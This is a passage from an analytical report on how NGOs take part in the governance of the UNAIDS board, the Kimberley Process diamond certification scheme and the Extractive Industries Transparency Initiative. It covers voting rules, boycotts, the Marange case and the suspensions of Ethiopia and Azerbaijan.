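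The delegation has also had to accept weaker wording to reach consensus. Its 2018 report on migrants led the board to call for better access to HIV services for them, but "in accordance with national law, context and priorities". A 2015 decision on services for people who use drugs has a similar clause about national contexts. The delegation got contentious subjects into agreed texts, but a government that imprisons drug users can accept such a clause without changing its policy.

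Funding was a problem even where governments were willing to act. In December 2017 the delegation proposed what became a global partnership against HIV-related stigma and discrimination, and sixteen countries had joined it by mid-2020. But when the board reviewed progress in December 2019, Nilo warned that political commitments would achieve little with "almost zero budgets", according to a communiqué from the PCB NGO Delegation (2019).

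### Two places on the search committee

Secrecy limited the value of civil society's seats on the committee that searched for a new executive director in 2019. The committee had five governments, four cosponsors and two NGO delegates. All of them signed non-disclosure agreements, so the two delegates could not consult the other eight NGO delegates or the organisations they represented. In a communiqué that June, the PCB NGO Delegation (2019) called this an unusual way for civil society to operate. The two delegates had to rely on their own judgement and principles because nobody could instruct them.

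The committee sent five names to the cosponsors, which recommended one or more to the UN Secretary-General. The Secretary-General then made the appointment. The governments had no vote on the final choice either. In December 2019 the board discussed giving itself a say in future appointments, but the idea won little support. A vote on the board would therefore not have given NGOs the power over this appointment that they have over the equivalent one at the Global Fund.

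### A survey of people who knew the delegation

For its 2020 history, the delegation surveyed people in civil society with direct experience of its work. Of the 50 who replied, 64% thought the delegation had made a "major difference" to the board and 28% thought it had made "some difference".

These figures are weak evidence of influence. Fifteen of the fifty respondents had been delegates. If all fifteen were among the 32 who chose "major difference", just under half of the others did (17 of 35). Seven respondents had never been involved with the delegation, so they had little basis for an answer. The delegation also had an interest in the result. It wrote the report, which included draft decisions for the board to recognise the delegation's work as best practice and fund its support office in full.

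The interviews have the same weakness. The delegation conducted seventeen, nine of them with former delegates, including one who had since joined the UNAIDS secretariat. Only one was with a government representative, Anne Hassberger of Switzerland's mission in Geneva, who praised the delegates for giving the board a sense of urgency and reminding it of the human side of the epidemic. The delegation did not interview the other 21 governments on the board, which were best placed to say whether the delegates had ever persuaded them.

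Of the respondents, 84% saw a major contribution by the delegation in bringing neglected issues to the board, 63% in making the board more effective and accountable, and 47% in influencing how other global health bodies are run. Even this friendly group thus rated the delegation lower on how institutions work than on raising neglected issues. On the last point, the delegation's history presents the UNAIDS board as an inspiration for the Global Fund's, which later gave NGOs the votes that UNAIDS had refused them.

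### Deciding by vote

The board usually decides by consensus. In November 2020 the delegation wrote that a recent meeting had used voting for the first time, but did not name the meeting or the issue. The closest match on record is a written ballot in April 2020 on the Bureau's proposal to hold the June meeting online, because the COVID-19 pandemic had made it impossible to meet in Geneva. By the 17 April deadline, 19 of the 22 governments had agreed, one had disagreed and two had not replied, according to Bureau minutes from UNAIDS (2020). The match is uncertain because governments cast these votes between meetings rather than at one.

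The ballot followed a rule for decisions between meetings, under which at least fifteen governments must reply and the majority view prevails. In theory, eight governments could carry a decision on a board of 38 members. If all 22 governments reply, eleven must vote against a decision to block it.

Voting weakens the NGOs because their influence depends on negotiation. When a decision needs consensus, one sympathetic government can hold out for wording the NGO delegates want, and the others have a reason to compromise with it in the drafting room, where the delegates are present. In a written ballot, governments answer yes or no to a finished text. Delegates can still lobby beforehand and influence the proposal through the Bureau, but they cannot offer an amendment during the vote or rely on one ally to block the decision.

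The meeting that followed was harder for the NGO delegates. The online sessions were shorter and left little time to negotiate decisions, according to a communiqué from the PCB NGO Delegation (2020). The board postponed the delegation's annual report to December and took comments on community-led services only in writing. Delegates also had weeks of preparatory calls, often very early or very late in their own time zones.

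The June meeting also extended the written procedure to a more important matter, the next UNAIDS strategy. The board asked for a proposal and planned to approve it between meetings by the end of October. Some members thought the board should avoid deciding on the strategy this way. The delegation won a longer timetable, which gave civil society more time to contribute. The official record confirms that the timetable changed to allow full consultation, but doesn't attribute the change to the NGOs.

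### Resolutions and money

The delegation's seats rest on two 1995 ECOSOC decisions, and some governments have called for a review of them. The delegates feared losing their seats if the Council reopened those decisions, and this fear affected their position on other matters.

The clearest example came after December 2018, when an independent panel reported that UNAIDS managers had failed to protect staff from sexual harassment, bullying and abuse of power. The civil-society delegation called for zero tolerance and new leadership. Governments then disagreed about how closely the board should supervise personnel matters, and whether closer supervision would require a new ECOSOC resolution. The delegation firmly opposed going back to ECOSOC, warning that this could weaken UNAIDS and lead to civil society losing its space on the board. It argued that the existing rules were good enough if members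 were more attentive and staff reported better.

The delegates may have been right, but they had a reason of their own to prefer the existing rules. Their seats were insecure, which can make delegates cautious about reforms they might otherwise support. By December 2019 the UN's inspectors had pointed out the board's lack of oversight in four consecutive reports. The delegation then supported stronger oversight that kept UNAIDS flexible, and it got two places on the working group that would propose how to do it.

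The delegation also depends on UNAIDS for money. Its support office helps to recruit delegates, arranges their travel, coordinates the annual report and keeps the records. Without the office, ten volunteers on five continents would struggle to prepare for two board meetings a year. An independent NGO hosts the office under the delegation's direction, but the UNAIDS secretariat pays for it, so the delegates help to supervise the secretariat staff who control their budget.

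There is little sign that UNAIDS funding kept the civil-society delegates quiet. In 2018 their representatives on the Bureau pushed to release the panel's report before the board met, and they called for new leadership while the executive director, Michel Sidibé, was still in office. The greater danger has been a shortage of money, because their support office must compete with other programs for funding when UNAIDS makes cuts.

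### The proposal to close UNAIDS

The proposal to "sunset" UNAIDS by the end of 2026 was part of UN80, Secretary-General António Guterres's programme for making the UN cheaper and more efficient during a severe funding shortage. Closing UNAIDS would have abolished its board, including the five NGO seats.

A working group of the board studied the programme's future and recommended making it much smaller and more focused. On 26 October 2026, two months before the proposed closing date, the board met in a special session in Geneva and rejected the closure. The decision was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a report by the Nairobi broadcaster Capital FM.

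The board saved a much reduced organisation. Cullinan reported that UNAIDS had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, and its secretariat has a budget of $85.1 million for 2026. Under the working group's plan, the secretariat will become a "hub" with four functions: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and accountability, and support for communities. The cosponsors will take over the technical work, and national institutions will gradually take over UNAIDS's work in individual countries.

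A transition team will write a costed plan for these changes and report to the board. Its members will be staff from the secretariat and the cosponsors, and two community representatives nominated by the NGO delegation. UNAIDS did not list any governments among the members, so communities will have places on the team that the board's voting members do not.

The delegation's contribution to the rejection is hard to determine. Byanyima thanked programme countries, donors, civil society and activists together for having "stood firm", without distinguishing the ten delegates from the many groups that campaigned outside the board. Governments also had their own reasons to keep UNAIDS, since countries with large epidemics rely on its help and donors use its data to decide where to spend. Every vote went the same way, so giving the NGOs a vote would not have changed the result. The delegates probably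 strengthened the case for UNAIDS, but there is no good evidence that the board would have accepted closure without them.

The NGO delegation's contribution is easier to see in its two places on the transition team. The board had also given it two places each on the working group that followed the harassment report, the search committee and the group that dealt with the inspectors' findings. After thirty years, governments seem to expect NGOs in any small group that prepares a major decision. No rule entitles the delegates to all these places, but the practice of including them has survived disputes over the board seats. It has probably given them more influence than anything in the 1995 resolutions.

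The outcome is still open. Byanyima's term ends in December 2026, and the Secretary-General, whose proposal the board rejected, will have to appoint an interim successor to manage the transition. The board's chair, the Dutch ambassador Erica Schouten, must report the decision to ECOSOC. If the Council decides that a smaller UNAIDS needs new founding rules, governments could reopen the resolutions that the delegation tried to keep closed in 2019. The two community representatives will also have very little money to argue over. Activities account for 39% of the secretariat's 2026 budget, or about $33 million, and support for communities has to compete with the other three functions for that money.

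## The Kimberley Process: observers in a scheme run by consensus

NGOs attend the Kimberley Process because governments invite them, whereas the NGOs on the UNAIDS board hold their seats under UN resolutions. NGO investigations nevertheless helped to start the Kimberley Process. In December 1998 the British campaign group Global Witness published a report on how diamonds paid for the rebel movement UNITA's war in Angola. In January 2000 Partnership Africa Canada, an NGO in Ottawa, published one on diamonds and the war in Sierra Leone. That May, South Africa invited governments, diamond companies and campaigners to a meeting in the town of Kimberley. According to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) by the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, the industry and the governments of diamond-producing countries feared a consumer boycott.

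The scheme came into force on 1 January 2003. Each shipment of rough diamonds must travel in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate from the exporting government. Members may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country outside the scheme loses legal access to the main markets. In 2004 governments used this penalty against the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it mined or legally imported. The scheme is not based on a treaty, so each member passes its own laws to meet the common standards. It now has 60 members representing 86 countries, with the EU counting as one member, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

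Only states and the EU can be members of the Kimberley Process. The diamond industry attends as an observer through the World Diamond Council. NGOs attend as observers through the Civil Society Coalition, which they formed in 2007 and which had eleven member groups in 2015. The council and the coalition have the same formal rights, but the industry has held more of the useful posts. In 2015 the council chaired one of the scheme's six working groups and committees, and governments chaired the other five.

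### What an observer may do

Governments decide what happens to the agenda items and draft texts that observers propose. The plenary adopts its agenda by consensus at the start of each session, so one government can keep an NGO's item off it. Governments can block each other in the same way. In November 2024 Russia used the consensus rule to stop Ukraine, Britain and others from discussing what the war in Ukraine meant for the diamond trade, according to the UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024).

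The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, the core document that defines a conflict diamond, allows only members to formally propose changes to it. Observers receive a copy of the proposal. Any member may raise another member's conduct with the chair, but the document does not give observers that right. Governments can send a review mission when there are credible signs of a serious breach, but only if the country concerned consents.

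An observer's objection cannot stop a decision in either the working groups or the plenary. The Kimberley Process rules of procedure make no exception for a member whose own conduct is under discussion, so a government accused of breaking the rules can object to a decision against itself.

The NGOs also have no guaranteed seat. In the core document, governments state only that they "intend to invite" civil society to plenaries, and the plenary may revoke an observer's invitation to a working group at any time. Consensus gives the NGOs some protection, because every government present, including any that support the coalition, would have to agree to revoke an invitation.

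Steven Benson of the World Diamond Council defends the consensus rule in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*. He argues that because the scheme has no legal authority over its members, the best way to keep their support is to get their agreement first. This is a good argument for consensus on new standards, which every government must write into its own law, but a much weaker one for requiring consensus to decide whether a government has broken standards it already accepted.

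### Inspections and outside reports

Observers come closest to equality with governments on inspection teams. The scheme expects each member to invite a review visit about every five years, and a team usually has three people from other governments, one from the industry and one from civil society. The NGO member can visit mines and customs offices with the others. Team members act as individual experts, and their report is supposed to give the whole team's opinion. Governments and observers can read it, but Benson acknowledges that the precise recommendations almost never become public. He thinks this secrecy allows franker discussion.

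The visits happen only if the country is willing to host them. In closing remarks to the 2025 plenary, published as *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit. It also said too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises that ignored corruption, environmental damage and the insecurity that feeds illegal trade.

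NGOs have sometimes had more effect by publishing their own investigations. In 2006 Brazil stopped exporting rough diamonds for six months and reformed its controls after a civil-society report exposed fraud. Another report that year gave evidence of serious violations in Venezuela, which withdrew from the diamond trade in 2008 but kept its membership. Mining continued there, and smugglers probably took most of the stones into Guyana and Brazil. The other governments never reached the consensus they needed to expel Venezuela, and the scheme had no good way to deal with a government that, unlike Brazil's, was unwilling to act on the evidence.

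### Marange

Tens of thousands of diggers and traders went to Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, after a large diamond deposit was found there in 2006. In 2008 government forces seized the area and killed at least 200 diggers.

The killings at Marange fell outside the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds, which covers only diamonds that finance rebels. The case against Zimbabwe therefore had to rest on the scheme's minimum standards, which require a government to control its diamond trade. In 2009 a review mission recommended suspending the country for at least six months. That November the plenary instead adopted a work plan under which Zimbabwe was to withdraw the army from the diamond fields, act against smuggling and let small-scale miners work legally. In the meantime, Zimbabwe needed the scheme's approval to export Marange stones.

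Members met in Tel Aviv in 2010 to discuss whether exports could resume. Shortly before the meeting, Zimbabwe had arrested Farai Maguwu, a campaigner who had documented violence and smuggling by the army in Marange. Several governments supported resuming exports anyway, but all-night talks ended without agreement, and the ban stayed in place. The coalition welcomed this as the "least bad" outcome, according to Global Witness.

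Consensus had helped the NGOs for once, because exports could not resume without a decision, and any government opposed to exports could block that decision. The coalition could not block a decision itself, so its success depended on governments that were willing to hold out, and on enforcement, which was already weak. That November, Global Witness's *Industry must refuse Zimbabwe diamonds certified by rogue monitor* (2010) urged traders not to buy Marange stones certified by Abbey Chikane, the scheme's monitor.

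When members met in Kinshasa in June 2011, the governments were discussing a new agreement with Zimbabwe. The coalition considered the agreement too weak to protect civilians and local activists or to keep illicit stones out of the trade. On 23 June the coalition walked out after issuing a statement that expressed "a vote of no confidence" in the scheme (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2011). The statement also criticised governments for staying silent over three meetings while Zimbabwe's minister showed other members no respect. The no-confidence declaration had no procedural effect.

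The groups walked out after the chair, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, cleared two companies to sell Marange stones, according to AFP's *Campaign Group Pulls Out of 'Failing' Blood Diamonds Scheme* (2011). The core document allows the chair to hold consultations when members disagree but does not mention a power to decide for them. That may be why governments considered the exports again at the plenary that November, also in Kinshasa.

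The coalition boycotted the plenary, fearing that governments would ignore its concerns about Zimbabwe. Global Witness reported that the governments agreed to let Marange exports proceed without any meaningful link to the 2009 work plan. The army was still deeply involved in mining, and smuggling was still widespread. The agreement also ended the official status of the Local Focal Point, a group of Zimbabwean civil-society representatives who monitored the fields and reported to the scheme. Its members kept their access to Marange but lost a status that had promised some protection to activists, whom the authorities had previously arrested and harassed.

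The walkout and boycott therefore won none of what the coalition wanted on Marange. In late 2012 governments also ended regular monitoring visits there, saying the mines now met the scheme's standards. The boycott did not cause the 2011 agreement, since the coalition could not have blocked it by attending. It may have made it slightly easier for the governments that had held out in Tel Aviv to agree, because nobody from civil society was there to question them. The NGOs' main achievement was keeping legal exports from Marange on hold for about two years before the agreement, with the help of those governments.

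### Global Witness leaves

Global Witness gave up its observer status on 5 December 2011. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, said it left because the scheme had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, years of rule-breaking by Venezuela, and the violence in Zimbabwe. Global Witness wanted governments to pass laws requiring companies to check their supply chains, with independent audits and regular public reports. Its campaigner Annie Dunnebacke told JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, that the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns" and would not come back.

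The World Diamond Council asked Global Witness to reconsider leaving. "You cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged," said the council's president, Eli Izhakoff. An organisation that leaves cannot join inspections, read confidential reports or propose wording, but it is also free of the confidentiality rules. After leaving, Global Witness published investigations into links between Zimbabwe's security forces and the country's diamond companies.

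Izhakoff's argument is persuasive only if engagement brings results. The council pointed to the two-year delay at Marange, which was a real result. It also said the scheme had suspended Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, but the coalition's guide contradicts this. Côte d'Ivoire had banned its own exports, Venezuela had stepped aside voluntarily, and the scheme did not use its suspension procedure until 2013, when rebels overthrew the government of the Central African Republic.

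Partnership Africa Canada stayed. Its research director, Alan Martin, told JCK that the group agreed with every reason Global Witness had given for leaving, but wanted to push for reform while the United States held the chair in 2012. Martin warned that other groups would consider leaving if the year passed without progress.

The remaining members of the coalition published their demands in the same week. They wanted human rights added to the scheme's standards, independent monitoring, publication of reports, graduated penalties, a small professional secretariat and an end to decision-making by consensus. An NGO reform agenda, *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), had already asked for human rights in the core document and for open publication of reports. Ian Smillie, formerly of Partnership Africa Canada, had left the scheme in 2009. He wrote that the veto had blocked almost every reform proposal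 for seven years.

The coalition was back in the monitoring working group by May 2012. That November, governments accepted the World Diamond Council's offer to provide administrative support, which gave the scheme something like a secretariat but put the industry in charge of it. Martin spoke of "small victories", according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Plenary Approves Administrative Support, Delays Decision on Definition* (2012). The American chair, Gillian Milovanovic, responded to calls for a broader agenda by saying that the scheme "cannot be all things to all people".

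In 2013 governments amended the core document to strengthen implementation, and agreed to ask members to let the scheme publish parts of their reports, as the Kimberley Process' *Johannesburg Plenary Communique 2013* (2013) records. Two years after the exit, the coalition had gained a little on transparency and administration, but nothing on human rights or consensus. The exit probably added some pressure, though the scheme had already begun its own review. Global Witness's demand for binding law was also unmet at first. The EU's 2017 regulation on conflict minerals did not include diamonds.

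### The boycott of 2016

In November 2015 governments accepted the United Arab Emirates as chair for the following year. All eleven coalition members announced a boycott, calling the choice a "red line" in IMPACT's *Civil Society Boycotts Conflict Diamonds Certification Scheme* (2015). IMPACT, then named Partnership Africa Canada, coordinated the coalition. The coalition objected that Dubai's lax import checks let in diamonds from conflict areas such as the Central African Republic. It also suspected traders of undervaluing stones in Africa to shift profits to Dubai, because diamonds left Dubai in 2014 with declared values on average 40% higher than on arrival.

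The World Diamond Council arranged mediation. *Why the NGOs and Dubai Still Can’t Get Along* (Bates, 2016) reports that the coalition set four conditions. The UAE had to introduce controls against undervaluation, cooperate with its trading partners on enforcement, take more care to keep out illicit stones and engage with watchdog groups. The talks broke down in May, and Martin said that the UAE had met none of the conditions.

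The UAE first responded to the proposal with a formal complaint that the coalition had referred to the report of the 2015 review visit to the UAE, according to a letter to the chair from the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2016). The confidentiality rules thus helped the government shift discussion from its own conduct to the NGOs'. The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, called the boycott misguided and noted that the UAE had passed a successful review, according to Gulf News' *Boycott by the Civil Society group is misguided, says UAE representative*.

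The coalition stayed away from the Dubai plenary that November, but the meeting went ahead. A plenary needs only a third of its member governments to open, and observers do not count towards that third. Bin Sulayem met other NGOs and African experts there instead, and announced $25,000 towards a proposed $105,000 fund for NGOs affiliated with the scheme, according to Diamond World's *UAE KP Chair holds Meetings with Civil Society Organisations* (2016). The coalition was wary of new funding arrangements and said that industry money alone could create an unacceptable conflict of interest. It relied on an EU grant that it managed itself.

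The boycott ended with the UAE's year as chair. In 2017 governments set up a committee to consider, among other things, a permanent secretariat and a fund to help poorer members and civil society take part. The secretariat was hardly a concession to the coalition, because the UAE had proposed one and the coalition had supported the idea in principle even during the boycott. The UAE returned as chair for 2024 and 2025, so the 2016 boycott had not led governments to treat the coalition's objections as a reason to reject a chair.

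### IMPACT leaves

IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, announced its withdrawal at the Brisbane plenary on 14 December 2017. IMPACT (2017) told the meeting that government controls did not provide the evidence needed to trace diamonds through the supply chain, so the certificates gave consumers false confidence. It also objected to a growing tolerance for personal attacks on NGO members. It wanted traceability and due diligence, with companies checking where their stones come from and what harm the trade does along the way.

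The two NGOs whose reports had helped to start the scheme had now left it. The coalition still had ten groups, nine in Africa and one in Belgium. In *Can the EU revive a troubled scheme against conflict diamonds?* (Chadwick and Cornish, 2018), Franziska Bieri, an academic who had written a book on the scheme, warned that it would look like a farce without the NGOs and that the smaller groups' contribution would depend on government funding. IMPACT's director, Joanne Lebert, thought other groups might leave too.

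The remaining groups reorganised, and Shamiso Mtisi, the Zimbabwean lawyer who had coordinated the Local Focal Point in Marange, became the coalition's coordinator in early 2018. The International Peace Information Service, the Belgian group, said at the time that it was considering whether to stay, but it was still a member in 2025.

At the New Delhi plenary of November 2019, within two years of IMPACT's exit, governments agreed new rules for inspections but again failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds. In a statement after the meeting, posted by the Kimberley Process (2019) itself, the coalition called the scheme a "government-dominated body" but said it would keep public attention on it while looking elsewhere for real solutions. The scheme did not adopt IMPACT's approach to supply chains, and IMPACT was still criticising it from outside in November 2025.

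### Why the others stayed

The coalition's stated purpose is to defend communities affected by diamond mining. In 2025 it said it had stayed in the Kimberley Process to bring their experience into meetings, monitor how governments applied the rules and press for reform. It can pursue these aims even when a plenary reaches no agreement, for example by telling officials about a shooting at a mine.

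The groups also had different things to lose by leaving. Global Witness and IMPACT could still publish from London and Ottawa, raise money abroad and campaign for other standards. For a small organisation in Zimbabwe or Cameroon, observer status brings meetings with ministers who might otherwise ignore it, and sometimes the kind of protection that the Local Focal Point briefly had. Since the groups agreed about the scheme's faults, this difference probably explains much of why some left and others stayed.

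The coalition stayed in the scheme but remained under pressure. In 2025 it complained that some governments were trying to limit its input and its role in oversight. At that year's plenary, Bin Sulayem, who was again the chair, used his closing speech to raise a mining company's complaint about a video the coalition had shown (Bin Sulayem, 2025, *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*).

### The definition of a conflict diamond

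The coalition's longest campaign has been to extend the definition beyond rebel groups. Attempts failed in 2012, 2019 and 2022. In 2025, African producing countries proposed new wording that the industry supported. It would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). It would also have added systematic or widespread violence to the acts that count. The coalition had been pushing for that phrase for more than eight years, and by the plenary in Dubai that November the text seemed close to consensus.

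The proposal still failed. The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine objected because it left out violence by governments. Many of those involved thought the EU was insisting on including it because of Russia's war in Ukraine, and Hans Merket, a coalition member, said the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. African producers and others rejected any mention of "state actors" as a threat to their sovereignty.

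Bin Sulayem blamed "a very small minority" and said that thirty countries, including every African country present, had supported the change. The coalition replied that "vetoes came from all sides". Both were describing the same deadlock, in which a few mainly Western governments blocked the proposed text and other governments would have blocked the text those objectors wanted.

The coalition agreed with the Western governments on the main point. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, told JCK that leaving out abuses by governments would lower the scheme's standards. The proposed definition would not have covered the killings at Marange, where the army shot miners. But it would have covered more than the existing one, and its failure left communities threatened by militias without that added protection. As an observer without a veto, the coalition could help write the text, but the governments decided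 whether the broader coverage was worth the omission.

Governments at the Dubai meeting also failed to choose a chair for 2026 or agree on a final communiqué. Israel had earlier blocked Qatar's bid for the chair, and South Africa opposed a third consecutive year for the UAE. India eventually took the post.

The industry tried again at the plenary in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026. "We need a decision on two words," the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told the opening session, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The meeting ended without a decision. In its closing assessment, reported by IDEX Online, the coalition said that governments could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war.

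Governments did agree on four administrative decisions in New Delhi. They approved the secretariat's 2027 budget and its funding arrangements for 2027 to 2029, settled how to handle years without a vice-chair, and chose Armenia to chair the scheme in 2028. The World Diamond Council wants Ghana, which takes over the chair in 2027, to reopen discussion of the definition. If governments still disagree, Ghana is to consult them under the core document.

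## The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative: votes counted by group

In the Kimberley Process only governments decide, and any one of them can block a decision. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) gives civil society five votes on its international board, and a decision that goes to a vote fails unless part of each group on the board supports it.

EITI is a non-profit association under Norwegian law, with a secretariat in Oslo. Oil, gas and mining companies in participating countries publish what they pay the government, and the government publishes what it receives. Anyone can compare the two figures and ask about a gap. By February 2016, 51 countries were taking part, according to EITI's board minutes (2016).

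Publishing the figures does little good where nobody can safely question them. Each member country therefore has a national group of officials, companies and civil society that oversees the reporting. The international board assesses each country through a process called validation, and can suspend or remove one that falls short. NGOs in the national groups work under the governments they monitor, so they depend on the board to object when a government harasses them.

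### Four of five can block

The board has 21 members with one vote each: the chair, nine representatives of countries, six of companies and five of civil society. At most three of the nine country seats go to supporting countries, which back the initiative from outside. The rest go to implementing countries, which publish their own figures.

Under the EITI's articles of association (EITI 2023), a decision by vote needs the support of at least 13 members, just under two thirds of the board. They must include a third of the members from each of the three constituencies and a third of those from implementing countries. The table is based on supporting countries filling all three of their seats.

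| Group | Seats | Yes votes needed | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Implementing countries alone | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Civil society | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Whole board | 21 | 13 | 9 |

Four of the five civil-society members can therefore block a decision that the other 17 members support. Three cannot do so alone, because yes votes from the other two meet the group's minimum. They would need six allies from other groups to leave the proposal short of 13 votes. At the Global Fund, civil society normally cannot block a decision without an outside ally.

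The coin-toss calculation used for the Global Fund assumes here that the five civil-society members vote together and the other 16 vote at random. A proposal the five oppose always fails, and one they support passes in 36,859 of the 65,536 combinations of the other members' votes. The five therefore decide the outcome 56% of the time, compared with about 8% for the three votes at the Global Fund. As before, this compares the rules, not actual influence.

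Staying away also has more effect at EITI. A decision needs 13 votes however many members attend, so a member who is absent without an alternate or a proxy has the same effect as one who votes no. The board also needs at least one civil-society member present to decide anything. If all five members and their alternates stayed away, the board could not take decisions at its meetings, whereas the coalition's boycotts could never block decisions at Kimberley plenaries.

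These numbers apply only if there is a vote. Under the articles, members must make every effort to reach consensus, and the chair decides whether a vote is necessary, whereas any voting member of the Global Fund's board can call one. Darby, Bickham and colleagues (2015), in *Review of International Governance and Oversight*, found that the board did not explicitly use its voting system. They noted that a constituency could in effect veto change by holding a common position. Clare Short, a former British development secretary who then chaired the board, considered such group discipline one of the board's most fundamental problems. Only a few of the reviewers' interviewees agreed, and the reviewers could not think of a rule that would reduce group discipline without doing more harm.

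Civil society also gained influence by attending meetings. Its members and alternates attended 93% of board meetings in the term under review, while alternates from implementing countries attended 57%. Civil society made up 26% of the board but 36% of the attendance at committee meetings, where members prepare most decisions. The reviewers, two of whom had sat on the board, worried more about the weak voice of implementing countries than about that of NGOs.

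Despite the high average, attendance varied within civil society. Its four representatives based in rich OECD countries attended 83% of their committee meetings, while the six based elsewhere attended 61%. Most committee meetings were held by telephone, and almost all board members outside the OECD complained of unreliable lines and translation. The representatives who lived with the problems that EITI addresses were therefore more likely to miss the detailed work.

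### Ethiopia: refused, then admitted

In 2010 the board rejected Ethiopia's application to join, the first time it had refused a country, according to Inter Press Service (2014). It objected to a 2009 charities law that barred NGOs from working on human rights if they received more than a tenth of their money from abroad. Anthony Richter, a board member, said the law would prevent civil society from being independent enough to take part. The board would not admit Ethiopia while the law remained in place.

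Ethiopia applied again in October 2013 with the law still in force. Shortly before the board met, Short wrote to three African civil-society representatives, Ali Idrissa, Faith Nwadishi and Jean-Claude Katende, urging them to accept the application. Short's *Open Letter on Ethiopia* argued that EITI "is not a human rights standard", that a candidate needs only enough space for civil society to work on EITI itself, and that a strict test would come later, at validation. Short also thought civil society in Ethiopia was no worse off than in many countries already in EITI, and that a refusal would leave Ethiopian groups with nowhere to go.

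Short's letter relied on what it called a clear and united voice of civil society in Ethiopia, and gave less weight to critics in the diaspora. This is the weakest part of the argument, because where a law restricts independent NGOs, the groups still able to speak are the ones the government tolerates, and their agreement cannot show what the others would have said. Human Rights Watch's *Extractive Industries Transparency Group Rewards Repression* (2014) described local activists the authorities had jailed or driven into exile for demanding more accountable government. Short's point about consistency was stronger, because the board had admitted other repressive governments.

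The three representatives, Idrissa, Katende and Nwadishi, objected to the letter itself. They replied that a chair should help the constituencies find a consensus, and that Short had taken a side in public. Their reply also showed that African civil society was split. At a meeting in Pointe-Noire, in the Republic of Congo, some had wanted to refuse Ethiopia for the same reasons as in 2010, while others were willing to admit it if its workplan dealt with the obstacles facing NGOs.

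The board admitted Ethiopia as a candidate on 19 March 2014. Some members opposed this and asked the board to note their reservations, according to EITI's *Ethiopia's application for 'candidature' approved* (2014). The announcement does not give their names or number. Rights advocates had asked for conditions on membership, but the board did not reach consensus on any. It recommended that Ethiopia's national group assess the limits on civil society's capacity and plan how to address legal barriers. This was close to what the second African camp wanted, except that Ethiopia did not have to do it before being admitted.

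Ethiopia could not join without a decision, so a united civil-society group could have kept it out by refusing to agree. If the rule in 2014 resembled the current one, four of the five members would have had to refuse, and the split among African groups made that difficult. Once the members settled for recording their reservations, the need for consensus worked against them, because any conditions also needed general support.

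EITI membership did not remove the 2009 law. Ethiopia replaced it in 2019, during reforms under a new prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

### The civil-society protocol

Short and the African representatives disagreed partly about how much freedom EITI should demand. The 2013 edition of the EITI Standard, the initiative's rulebook, required governments to provide "an enabling environment" for civil society and to respect the fundamental rights of people substantively engaged in EITI. It was not obvious how the board should judge whether a particular country met these requirements.

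The civil-society protocol, which is part of the Standard, covers five points: whether people involved in EITI can speak freely about the process and about how the country manages its resources; whether their organisations can operate, which includes registering and receiving money; whether they can associate with one another and with other groups; whether they can take full part in designing, carrying out and evaluating the national process; and whether they have access to public decision-making. The board adopted a strengthened version of the protocol with the 2016 Standard.

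These tests also cover what happens outside the national group's meetings. An assessor who looked only at attendance would miss a government that let an NGO attend every meeting but froze its bank account. The protocol also protects people outside the national group if they are substantively involved in EITI, but it may not cover a journalist who exposes corruption unrelated to oil or mining. A government that breaks the protocol risks its standing in EITI but has no obligation to the victims.

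### Azerbaijan: suspended, then gone

Azerbaijan was one of EITI's founding signatories and became a full member in 2009. In April 2015 the board downgraded it to a candidate because of its treatment of civil society. At the time, some thought the board should have expelled Azerbaijan, while others thought a deadline was enough, according to a press article reposted in Mines and Communities' *Transparency initiative debates way forward*.

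In October 2016 the board found that Azerbaijan had made meaningful progress on the Standard as a whole but not satisfactory progress on civil society. It gave the government four months to make specific changes, which according to Human Rights House Foundation (2017) included simplifying the registration of NGOs and of grants from foreign donors. The grant rules let officials cut off an organisation's money without arresting anybody. According to JAMnews' *Azerbaijan’s membership in the prestigious international organization suspended*, EITI had also asked the authorities to lift travel bans on activists and unfreeze their accounts.

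Azerbaijan changed some regulations in January 2017. In February, 22 human rights groups wrote to the board calling for the country's suspension, while other NGOs opposed it. According to Turan's *EITI Board Meeting Has No Consensus on Azerbaijan*, the government used a large group of friendly NGOs to lobby EITI. These NGOs maintained that the government had met the board's demands, but independent groups disputed this. Because Azerbaijani civil society was divided, the board had to check the claims against the list of changes it had asked for.

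In Bogotá on 9 March 2017, the board decided that Azerbaijan had not fully met the corrective actions on civil society and suspended it. Azerbaijan announced the next day that it was leaving. bne IntelliNews' *Financing for landmark gas project at risk after Azerbaijan quits EITI* reported that Shahmar Movsumov, who ran the state oil fund, called the decision unfair and said that EITI had shifted far from transparency in the extractive industries.

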